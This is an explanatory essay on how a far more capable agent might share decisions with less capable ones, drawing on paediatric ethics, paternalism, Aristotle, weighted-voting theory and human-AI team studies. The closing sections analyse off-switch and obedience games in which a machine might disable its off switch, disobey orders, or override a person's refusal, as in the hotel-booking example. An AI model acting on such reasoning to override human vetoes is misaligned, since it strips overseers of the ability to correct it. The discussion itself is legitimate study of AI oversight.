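# Whether and how a far more capable agent should share decisions with less capable ones

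## What it means to share a decision between very unequal agents

Decisions often affect parties who differ greatly in their ability to make them. Parents decide for and with children, doctors with patients, governments with citizens, and people with the animals in their care. In each case, one party is more capable, meaning better at judging, predicting and acting. Greater capability does not imply greater moral worth, so a surgeon's life counts for no more than a toddler's. Philosophers have asked since antiquity what the more capable party owes the other when a decision affects both, and some writers on artificial intelligence now ask the same about machines that would outdo people at nearly everything.

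Sharing a decision with a less capable agent could mean securing a good outcome for it, or it could mean giving it a part in deciding. Even in ordinary family life, one can happen without the other. Suppose a ten-year-old girl has arthritis in her knees and wrists, and either of two drugs would control it. She would get one by drip at the hospital, missing a day of school every month. Her father would give her the other at home as a weekly injection. The doctor thinks the drip would protect her joints slightly better, and the father would accept either. The girl hates needles but hates missing school more, and so far no one has asked her which drug she would prefer.

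Suppose the two adults weigh her joints, her fear and her schooling, and pick the treatment that is best for her overall. They have looked after her interests completely but given her no decision right, meaning a recognised power over the decision, such as being consulted, vetoing, voting or deciding alone. If they instead left the choice to her, she would have a decision right, but she might choose badly and suffer for it.

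The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes two theories of rights that lean towards opposite sides of this line. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to impose a duty on others, so the girl can have a right to treatment whether or not anyone listens to her. On the will theory, a right is a protected choice to enforce or waive another person's duty, so a child who cannot yet choose has no rights unless a representative chooses for her.

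Adults who try to choose for a child as she would if she were older and wiser still end up relying on their own judgment of what is good for her. John Rawls, the political philosopher, proposed roughly this test for a guardian, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on children raises a good objection to it. If the test refers to the woman she will become, that woman depends partly on what the adults choose now, and each possible future woman might approve of the choice that produced her. If it refers to the girl as she is today, without her childish beliefs and wants, it is hard to say what remains of her to consult.

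### The forms of sharing

The table lists several ways adults can give her some part in the decision, roughly from those that give her the least power to those that give her the most.

| Form | What it would give the ten-year-old |
|---|---|
| Being told | The doctor explains her illness, both drugs and what each will feel like. Her reply need not change anything. |
| Being consulted | The adults ask what she wants, and why, before they choose. |
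| Required consent | Treatment starts only if she says yes. |
| Veto | The adults' choice goes ahead unless she says no. |
| Own sphere | She alone decides a set of matters, such as which arm, which weekday and who sits with her. |
| Vote | She, her father and the doctor have one vote each, and two votes settle it. |
| Joint decision | Nothing starts until all three have worked out a plan that each accepts. She can propose as well as refuse. |

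The largest step comes after consultation. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways public authorities involve citizens, and complained that people whom officials only inform or consult have no assurance that anyone will heed them. Even at placation, a higher rung, citizens may advise while the powerholders keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to gain power at partnership, where they can negotiate and trade. The girl is in a similar position when the adults consult her. She has a right to be heard instead of a right to choose, so she can only try to influence whoever does choose.

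How much the girl's answer can change the decision depends on why the adults ask her. The doctor might ask what she dislikes about the drip so that he can persuade her to accept it, or so that he can learn which treatment would suit her. Or the adults might treat her wish as a reason in its own right, because it is her body and her school year, and accept a slightly worse drug on that account. A doctor who could already predict all her answers would not need to ask for information, but he might still owe it to her to give her wish some weight.

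Requiring someone's consent differs from giving them a veto when they say nothing. When a frightened ten-year-old stays silent about a proposed treatment, the treatment is blocked if the doctor needs her consent, but can go ahead if she has only a veto. For research with children in the United States, the eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions* (1983) defines assent as affirmative agreement and does not count "mere failure to object." Consent and a veto give a confident adult nearly the same power, but the difference matters more when the less capable party finds it harder to speak up.

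How useful a veto is also depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If she can refuse the drip, the adults will probably turn to the injection, which is what she wanted. If she can only refuse treatment altogether, using her veto means damage to her joints.

Arnstein's ladder treats every step up as an improvement, which is reasonable between officials and residents who can judge their own affairs. It fits a child less well, since adults who left the choice of drug entirely to a ten-year-old might be abandoning her. Taub (2003), in *Learning to Decide*, describes a spectrum for paediatric medicine. It runs from informing the child, through consulting her and exploring the reasons for her preferences, to treating her as the main decision-maker, who may give or withhold consent. Her place on it depends on her development and on how serious the decision is. The same young child might decide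 where the needle goes in, while the adults only inform or consult her about another course of chemotherapy. Taub admits that the framework is basic and that little research exists on how to assess a child's aptitude or on the effects of shared decisions.

Taub's needle site is an own sphere, meaning complete power over a small matter. Such power can be valuable because, as the Council of Europe's *Guide to children's participation in decisions about their health* points out, what seems trivial to adults can matter a great deal to a child. The guide adds that in practice adults may listen to children only when little is at stake, and that the more serious the matter, the less likely adults are to consider a view that differs from their own. An own sphere can then serve as consolation for having little say in serious decisions. The Council of Europe wants children's views to have a real influence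 on those decisions too, even where the law does not let children consent.

A vote appears late in the table but may still give the girl very little say. When three voters choose between two drugs, her vote decides the matter only if the adults split. If her father sides with the doctor nine times in ten, she decides one case in ten, and a veto over the drip would have served her better. Under joint decision she can't be outvoted, but the parties may deadlock. In *Pediatric decision-making*, the American Medical Association advises clinicians to consult an ethics committee or a similar body when disagreements about a patient's treatment or best interest persist. If that body can also break the tie, it has the final decision right, and the girl's share depends on how it treats her views.

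### Capability and the two kinds of gap

One party can be much better at prediction and still not know what the other wants. The doctor, whom we have so far treated as the more capable party, can predict far better than the girl what each drug will do to her joints over ten years. But he doesn't know how much missing a day of school matters to her, and he can't learn that from pharmacology.

Capability consists of several abilities, so one party clearly ranks above another only when it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Otherwise the ranking depends on which abilities the decision requires. In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle mocked the idea of ranking people on a single scale. If every kind of superiority could be traded against every other, he argued, enough height would outweigh virtue as a claim to office. He thought the best flutes should go to the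 best flute-player, however low his birth. He also noticed that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

The size of the capability gap between two parties matters less than whether the less capable one can still check the other's work. The gap is bounded when such checking is possible and radical when it is not. Checking is usually easier than doing. The girl's father could never have picked out these two drugs himself, but he can ask a second doctor, and he can see in three months whether the swelling has gone down. To the objection that only physicians can call a physician to account, Aristotle answered that an intelligent layman who has studied medicine can judge as well. The gap is radical for a newborn or a dog at the vet's, because neither can check the treatment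 in any of these ways.

The ten-year-old is somewhere in between. She can find out for herself whether the injection hurts as much as the doctor said, but she cannot test what he says about her knees at forty. So the gap between the same two people can be bounded on one matter and radical on another.

Being told and giving consent both depend on understanding. When the gap in capability is very large, the less capable party cannot test the description it agrees to, so its consent is really an act of trust. A veto, or the right to decide some matters alone, keeps more of its value, since a child can refuse a needle without knowing any immunology. But she may be unable to tell whether the adults have arranged the options to make refusal unlikely.

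### Authority, advice and paternalism

A doctor can be an authority on arthritis without having authority over the patient, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains how philosophers distinguish theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, and a doctor's diagnosis is the standard example. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. On one common view, it has a normative power, the ability to place others under new duties.

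Such a directive gives a reason that does not depend on its content. If the father says they are going to the hospital on Tuesday, the girl has a reason to go on Tuesday because he said so, and she would have had the same sort of reason if he had said Wednesday. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher, added that a directive also excludes some of the reasons against following it, so the girl has a reason not to act on her own opinion that Wednesday would be better. A manager's order can exclude an employee's opinion about the most efficient way to do a job without excluding the job's danger as a reason against doing it.

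Authority here means practical authority, a right to decide for others that gives them a reason to comply. Good advice gives people a reason to believe the adviser, and they may have excellent grounds for following it, but it doesn't put them under a duty to do so. Some philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, reject this distinction and hold that the state can at most be an expert on the duties people already have. If they are right, a party that knew enough about duty would have all the authority anyone can have, and the capability gap would matter far more to who should decide than most writers think.

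A party without authority over another may still act paternalistically, overriding or bypassing the other's choice for the other's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyses this as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will benefit them. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper, explicitly includes interference with a person's decision-making. This kind is more likely when the gap in capability is wide, because the more capable party seldom has to force anyone. If a doctor never mentions the injection, the family will "choose" the drip. Even an honest doctor has to mention one drug first, and defenders of nudging, which changes how options appear without removing any, point out that every arrangement makes some choices more likely than others.

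Superior prediction supports weak paternalism much better than strong paternalism. A weak paternalist corrects only people's means, for example by making a driver wear a seat belt when he himself prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist also overrides their ends, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he really prefers the wind in his hair to safety. The doctor may know that the girl is wrong to expect the injection to stop the pain by Friday, but it is much less clear that anything he could know would make her wrong to care so much about school.

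Soft paternalism interferes only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, someone stops a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge, makes sure he knows about the damage, and lets him go on if he insists. This works because someone can explain the damage to him. When one agent is far more capable than the other, the explanation may never succeed, and an interference meant to be temporary could continue indefinitely. Mill also held that the paternalist has to make the case for interfering with an adult of sound mind, while for a child the burden falls on whoever objects. One of the harder questions in the subject is whether a wide enough gap in capability would put adults back in the child's position.

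### Aristotle's two statements of the problem

In the *Politics* (III.13), Aristotle considers the extreme case, in which the virtue and political capacity of one person, or a few, are beyond comparison with those of all the rest. Earlier in the chapter, he answers ordinary people who claim power because they are better or richer by saying that the many, taken together, may be better and richer still. That answer fails against someone whom the rest cannot match even together. Aristotle argues that treating such a person as an equal would be unjust to him, so he cannot be part of the state. He is like a god among men, and anyone who tried to make laws for him would deserve the retort that the lions gave in a fable when the hares demanded equality in the council of beasts.

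Greek democracies temporarily banished citizens who grew too powerful. Aristotle sees some justice in this when a citizen has too much wealth or too many friends, but he thinks nobody would say that a city should exile a man for outstanding virtue. He also thinks the citizens could not rule such a man, because that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus and dividing up his offices. He concludes that the only course left is for everyone to obey the man gladly, as king for life.

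Aristotle does not consider letting such a man rule on some matters while the citizens decide others, or letting them veto his decisions. His conclusion rests on the man's virtue as much as on his ability, so it does not support rule by someone who only predicts and plans better than everyone else. The chapter also gives the citizens no way to tell whether a more capable ruler is virtuous.

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepts more inequality between friends. Parent and child can be friends, and so can ruler and ruled. Neither gets the same from the other or should expect to, and the better of the two should receive more love than he gives, which restores a kind of equality. But friendship depends on equality more than justice does, and a great enough difference in virtue, wealth or anything else destroys it. Aristotle says that friendship can survive large differences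 and that no one can fix the exact point where it ends, but that it is impossible when one party is as distant as a god.

He then asks whether people wish their friends the greatest of goods, such as becoming gods, since they would lose friends who became gods. He answers that a friend wishes the other well as the human being he is. A less capable party could likewise wish the more capable one well while hoping that the gap in capability does not widen much further.

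Neither passage gives the far superior party a reason to share its decisions, but other arguments do. A less accurate judgement may still correct some of the errors in a more accurate one, so that sharing leads to better decisions. The less capable party may know things, above all what it wants, that the other can learn only by giving it a say. Even always knowing better may not give one party authority over another. The less capable party may have a claim to take part that does not depend on its ability. Mill, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought a person's own plan of life best "because it is his own mode", and the less capable party's way of life may be worth protecting for the same reason. A share in decisions may also be the only protection the less capable party has if the other turns out to be careless or hostile, or changes its mind.

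## When a less accurate judgement improves a more accurate one

Suppose a specialist has to say whether an infection is causing the swelling in a patient's knee. She is right about such questions 99% of the time, while a trainee who examines the same knee is right 60% of the time. If only accuracy matters, she should ignore the trainee's judgement when there is just one trainee, but not when there are enough of them. A standard result in decision theory gives the number needed.

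### Weighing judges by their accuracy

The result applies to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake cost the same. The judges must also err independently, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that such a group does best with a weighted vote. If *p* is the probability that a judge is right, the judge's weight should be

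$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction is the odds that the judge is right, which are 99 to 1 for the specialist and 3 to 2 for the trainee. Odds from independent judges multiply when they agree and divide when they disagree. If the specialist says the knee is infected and the trainee says it isn't, the odds of infection are 99 divided by 1.5, or 66 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total. The specialist's weight is 4.60 and the trainee's is 0.41.

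One trainee therefore never changes the verdict. His disagreement lowers the chance that she is right from 99% to 98.5%, but the two of them together are no more accurate than she is alone. Game theorists call such a voter a dummy. The best weight for a judge's vote depends only on his own accuracy, but as Shapley and Grofman point out, his power also depends on who else is voting. In a group of three whose accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule lets the 70% judge decide everything. If the 55% judge improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, and the 60% judge's vote can then change the verdict even though his accuracy is the same.

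It takes twelve trainees who all disagree with the specialist to outweigh her. A larger group doesn't have to be unanimous. Among 101 trainees, a split of 57 to 44 against her is enough, because trainees on opposite sides cancel out and leave a margin of thirteen.

Twelve trainees can outvote the specialist, but they add little to her accuracy. They rarely all contradict her, and when they do, they are right only about 57% of the time. Including them in the decision therefore prevents only about five mistakes in a million cases. The 101 trainees, by contrast, would be right about 98% of the time by simple majority, even without her. This illustrates a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, that if independent judges are each right more often than not, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Combining the 101 trainees' judgements with the specialist's,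 using the correct weights, cuts the error rate from her 1% to about a quarter of 1%.

It takes fewer weak judges to improve a decision when the better judges are not so far ahead. Shapley and Grofman consider two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. If one of the better judges decides alone, the decision is right 90.0% of the time. Giving all five an equal vote lowers this to 87.7%. The best rule lets the two better judges decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises accuracy to 92.7%. The weaker judges can therefore improve the group's accuracy, but giving them too much power can lower it.

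### Unknown accuracy and changing confidence

All these calculations assume that everyone's accuracy is known. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich studied groups that have to estimate it from past performance, and found that no voting rule is then best for every possible set of true accuracies. If a specialist has been right in all of her ten recorded cases, her estimated accuracy is 100%, and the formula gives her infinite weight. For such short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule that weights each judge by estimated accuracy minus one half. This rule gives an outstanding judge too little weight. Even if the estimates were exactly right, five trainees would be enough to outweigh the specialist, when it should take twelve.

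The more capable party needs a long record that others can check before it can claim full weight for its judgement in a shared decision. It can build one if the gap in capability is limited. But if the gap is very large, the less capable party may be unable to tell whether past answers were right, and would then have no sound basis for deciding how much weight to give either party's judgement.

Average accuracy also hides differences between cases. Suppose the specialist is almost certain about most knees but only 55% sure about this one. Her weight for this case is 0.20, so a trainee who is still 60% accurate should decide. A pair can therefore be more accurate than its better member alone. But cases that are hard for her are often hard for him too. If his accuracy on this knee falls to 51%, his weight falls to 0.04 and she should decide.

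The more capable party must also recognise its own doubt and report it honestly. In practice, it therefore decides when the less capable one gets a say, unless someone else can check its confidence against its results.

### Shared errors

The most important assumption is that judges err independently, and it is also the one that real groups are most likely to break. Suppose the twelve trainees all learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer. Together they should then count as one trainee, with a weight of 0.41. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes an election in which voters' information is not independent and the better candidate wins with the same probability however many people vote.

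Lundberg (2017) explains that Condorcet's result still holds when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Without some such limit, even an infinitely large group may do badly, which is part of his case that expertise keeps its value. The same is true of the specialist and her trainees. If she taught them, they may repeat her mistakes and so fail to help in the only cases where she needed it.

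Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members tend to err together, finding the best decision rule within each bloc, and then weighting the blocs as if each were a single judge. They also construct a strange case in which a unanimous verdict must be wrong. One of three judges, nobody knows which, is always wrong, and each of the others is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right in 81% of cases. Following the majority when the judges split, but doing the opposite when they all agree, is right in 82%. So a group that wants to use its weaker members well needs to know how their errors relate to everyone else's, as well as how often each member errs.

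### Diversity against ability

Voting combines answers to a question that someone has already framed. Many decisions first require someone to find a good option, and a weaker partner can help with that by continuing from where a stronger one gets stuck. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team chosen at random from a diverse population of problem solvers outperformed a team of the best individuals.

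*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this could happen. There are four possible solutions, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Three solvers, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, each take the current solution and either improve it or leave it alone.

| Current solution | Ann reaches | Ben reaches | Cal reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth ¼ | B | A | B |
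| B, worth ½ | B | C | B |
| C, worth ¾ | D | C | C |
| D, worth 1 | D | D | D |

Ann is the best solver, with solutions worth 0.75 on average over the four starting points, while Ben and Cal each average 0.69. But if Ann starts at A, she gets stuck at B, and a copy of her would get stuck there too. Ben can move from B to C, and from there Ann can reach the best solution. Together they always reach it.

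Cal is exactly as able as Ben, but he is no help to Ann because she can already make every improvement he can. Without Ann, Ben and Cal never get from C to D. So what a weaker solver adds depends on whether he can make progress where the stronger one can't, and that can't be judged from his average score.

Hong and Page simulated the same process on a larger scale. They gave random values to 2,000 points, and each solver searched for the highest value by trying three step sizes between 1 and 20, which allowed 6,840 different solvers. Ten solvers chosen at random, taking turns, beat the ten with the best individual scores. Hong and Page also stated a theorem, which became known as "diversity trumps ability," that was intended to explain this result.

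The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, and that whenever the search reaches a solution that isn't the best, some solver in the pool can improve on it. These assumptions already imply that the whole pool will succeed and that any one member will sometimes fail.

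The theorem's comparison also relies on unlimited copies of each solver. Thompson's illustration has six distinct solvers, and fifty random draws from them will almost certainly include all six. The "best" team is the best fifty of 10,000 draws, which will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top solver. It isn't surprising that six different solvers beat one solver copied fifty times. The result is also of little use to an employer, because ten people hired to paint a house would divide the work rather than all paint the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would.

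This seems to me the decisive objection to the theorem as an argument about people. The simulation used no clones, so it needs a separate answer. Thompson repeated the simulation and found that teams built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random team. She concluded that randomness explained the success. Daniel Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected most of her criticisms but thought her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the original explanation.

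The simulated problem may matter more than either explanation. When every point has a random value, success on one stretch does little to predict success on the next, so there is little expertise to have. On smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values, teams of top performers tend to win. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, and individual ability more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

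The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013) built an argument for democracy on these ideas. She argued that, other things being equal, a more inclusive group is smarter. An assembly can only be so large, so she proposed choosing its members by lottery, which would bring in more ways of thinking than elections do. She assumed that ordinary citizens are competent enough for most political questions. Brian Kogelmann questioned that assumption in a paper reported by the blog Equality by Lot (2026). He examined the objection that citizens chosen by lot would govern worse than elected officials because they have lower cognitive ability.

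Romaniega objects that politics doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In the model, everyone ranks the solutions the same way, no one makes a solution worse, and the group stops only when every member agrees that the solution can't be improved. Citizens disagree about which outcomes are best, and a confident but mistaken contribution can set a group back. Romaniega adds that the mathematics, properly applied, would support a form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, although even a proof that experts decide better wouldn't settle whether they have a right to rule.

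Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, but defends the mechanism of "baton-passing", in which one person improves on what another has left. He argues that baton-passing can also work in bargaining, where the parties have different values. This supports including people who can make useful changes that others would miss, but not preferring less able people in general or assuming that any particular addition will help.

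### Whether the argument extends to a mind unlike ours

The argument for including people in decisions with a mind very different from ours holds only if people can make progress where that mind gets stuck. If it is better at everything, people may be in Cal's position, able to make only improvements that it would have made anyway. Such a mind would probably make different mistakes from ours, but that doesn't settle whether people can make improvements it would have missed.

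Each party must also be able to recognise the other's improvements. Ann and Ben rank the four solutions identically, and each can take over whatever the other produces. A person working with a much more capable agent might be unable to understand its partial solution, let alone improve it. Or the two might disagree about what counts as better, so the agent could see the person's change as damage. Barrett's point about bargaining offers a way round disagreements over values, but the parties still need to understand each other's proposals.

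A useful partner may not stay useful. Ann needs Ben only for the move from B to C, and if she learns to make it herself, she will never need him again. A more capable agent could ask people for their methods, copy the good ones, and run many different searches of its own. It would then have most of the benefits of diversity without giving anyone else a decision right. People would remain useful for longer if they kept producing new ideas, or if the agent still had to ask them what they wanted. But people can contribute ideas without having the power to reject the result, so better judgement is a stronger argument for consulting them than for giving them a vote or a veto.

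### Teams of people and machines

In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a freestyle chess tournament in which entrants could use any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong chess programs, but two American amateurs using three computers won. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed their win to how they directed their computers. He concluded that weak players with computers and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and stronger players with computers and a worse process.

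The amateurs were worse at chess than the grandmasters they beat. They were skilled at knowing when to question a program and which positions to make it examine more deeply, which is the case-by-case weighting that lets a less accurate judge help. This worked because the programs of the time still misjudged some positions in ways that people could recognise. As engines improved, such positions became rare, and a person who now overrules a top engine will usually choose a worse move. Correspondence chess still allows people to use engines, but nearly all top-level games end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the human adds anything.

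Research on other tasks found a similar dependence on who was better to begin with. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each result, it compared a person and an AI system working together with whichever of them did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better."

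The average combines opposite results. Adding people to the AI tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI alone, and to reduce it when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. People had the final decision and overruled the AI too often. If we treat these figures as average accuracies of independent judges, the AI's weight is 0.99 and a person's is 0.20, so the better rule was to follow the AI every time, which would have given 73%.

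In another experiment, on identifying birds from pictures, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. A team can beat both its members only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell, often enough, whose answer to trust. The people in this experiment knew enough about birds to do that. In the hotel experiment, the people were barely better than chance themselves, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

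These results reflect how people used the AI in those experiments, and a better procedure might have produced better results from the same judgements. A fixed weighted vote would at least have stopped the people in the hotel experiment from making the result worse. The kind of task also mattered. MIT Sloan (2024) reported that combining people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed much more promise in creative work, where each can contribute different parts of the product.

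The experiments in the meta-analysis ended before far stronger AI systems appeared, so its average result doesn't measure current AI. The split between its results may last longer: human involvement tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where the AI was better than people, but not on the others. As AI systems become better than people at more tasks, human involvement would tend to reduce accuracy on more of them, unless people can still identify the cases in which the AI is wrong.

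In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether capable systems involve people at the right time. They put a language model and a person in a maze with a shared target. Each controlled one figure, and only one figure could move on each turn. The model chose whether to move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a recommended direction. The researchers varied which figure started closer to the target.

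Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. When their own route was as short as the person's or shorter, they almost always moved themselves. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first turn about 80% of the time. The weakest model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person in roughly 60% to 65% of its decisions regardless of whose route was shorter. A model that often asks for help may therefore be sharing the work well, or it may be unable to do the work alone.

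Four of the researchers played all 480 games, so the experiment is weak evidence of how other people would fare. The people were useful because they had a better position in the maze, not because they had better judgement. The model had a complete map, while the person saw only the nearby part of the maze. Whenever a model gave the person a move on the first turn, it also recommended which way to go, and the strong models hardly needed the person's opinion about the route.

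## What only the less capable party knows

When both sides can examine a fact, weaker judges can improve a decision about it only if they catch some of the stronger judge's mistakes. But a person usually knows what she wants better than anyone else does, as the girl with arthritis knows how much she minds missing school. Computer scientists have used this point to argue formally that a machine that aims to serve a person, but is unsure what she wants, does better by letting her overrule it. She doesn't need to understand how the machine works, as long as she can tell whether she wants what it proposes.

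### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on what the person values, which only she knows. The machine starts with probabilities for what she might value and revises them as it watches her act. It should learn to help her get what she wants, rather than to want the same things. If she drinks coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee.

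Both players gain when the machine learns what the person values, so she has a reason to teach it, and the best way to teach it may differ from what she would do alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs paperclips and staples. She makes two items by hand while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the machine knows only that the two values add up to 1, with every split equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, the machine will overestimate her preference for them and make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the machine will make 50 of each, worth 50.

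She contributes almost nothing to the output, but her tastes determine what the machine produces. Even so, she has no right to decide, because the machine interprets what she did and then decides alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same researchers, then gave the person a veto. The machine can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and stopping is worth 0. *U* may be negative, and the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

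If she never errs, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring to her yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. For any single value of *U*, this is at least as good as acting, which yields *U*, and at least as good as stopping, which yields 0. What holds for every possible value also holds on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

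where 𝔼 is the average over the machine's probabilities. The left side is what the machine can expect from deferring, and the right side is the better of acting and stopping. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might help and might also do harm.

Suppose the machine is clearing out her flat and finds a box of old letters. Throwing them away is worth +10 to her if she wants the space and −10 if she treasures them, and the machine estimates the chances at 60% and 40%. Throwing them away without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and leaving them alone yields 0. Asking her first yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she will agree if she wants the space and refuse if she treasures them. Asking is better than not asking by 4 because it prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases.

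The gain depends on her answer reflecting what she wants. Lightning could also stop the machine, but it would be as likely to strike when the letters were clutter as when she wanted to keep them, so the machine would gain nothing by exposing itself to lightning.

People also make mistakes. If she errs with probability *e*, perhaps because she confuses this box with another, asking her yields

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 10 = 6-10e$$

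This is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.4, the machine's chance of being wrong. The table shows how this limit falls as the machine becomes more confident that she wants the letters gone.

| Machine's confidence | Acting yields | Asking her yields | Asking pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
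| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

When the possible loss equals the possible gain, the machine should defer to the person if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. She starts with an advantage because she knows what she wants, but the machine can learn this too, and her mistakes about other things weaken the case for deferring to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs less when more is at stake. In their model, her chance of a wrong answer is 1/(1 + exp(|*U*|/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β at 10, she would be wrong 27% of the time when 10 points were at stake, but only about once in 22,000 times when 100 were. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its gain from deferring is

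$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π̇ is how much her chance of agreeing rises as the action becomes more valuable to her, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her corrections are not random, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random.

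The assumption about stakes is generous to people who are far less capable than the agent. The same paper describes a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and calls it irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. She may know she wants to get there safely, but she can't tell whether the car is driving badly, and being in danger doesn't make her judgment more reliable.

Designers could strengthen the machine's incentive to defer by making it less sure of itself, but it would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from, so oversight may reduce machines' usefulness more as they take on more complicated work.

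### When the machine has reason not to ask

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, considered a machine that repeatedly receives orders from a person and can disobey them. They proved that perfect obedience is best only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a machine with an accurate model of her does better by inferring what she wants from her orders and acting on that. It mostly obeys at first, but obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. A more erratic person eventually gains more from such a machine, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are worse evidence.

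All this assumes that the machine can represent everything she cares about. In simulations where its model left some things out, it disobeyed too often, and she could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient machine. A model that considered only space and tidiness, for example, could not represent her affection for old letters, so the machine would treat her wish to keep them as a mistake. Including irrelevant features did much less harm and made the machine more obedient. Milli and colleagues also proposed a test in which the machine obeys a fixed number of orders without question, ten in their simulation, while checking how often its model can account for a first order. If the model often fails, it is probably missing something, and the machine should go on obeying.

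Even a good model of the person might not be enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a machine that is 90% sure a traveller called Alice will like an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so booking without asking yields 40 on average. If Alice's answers are always accurate, asking yields 40.5. If they mislead with probability *e*, asking yields 40.5 − 41*e*, so the machine does better not to ask once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. The limit would be 10% if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but Alice loses 45 on average by wrongly refusing the hotel and only 5 by wrongly accepting it.

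The example also shows how consulting Alice differs from giving her a veto. If 2% of her answers are misleading, a "no" still leaves a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it would be worth about 2.8 points on average. Listening to her before deciding would never lower the machine's expected score, but in this case the machine would book the hotel whether she said yes or no.

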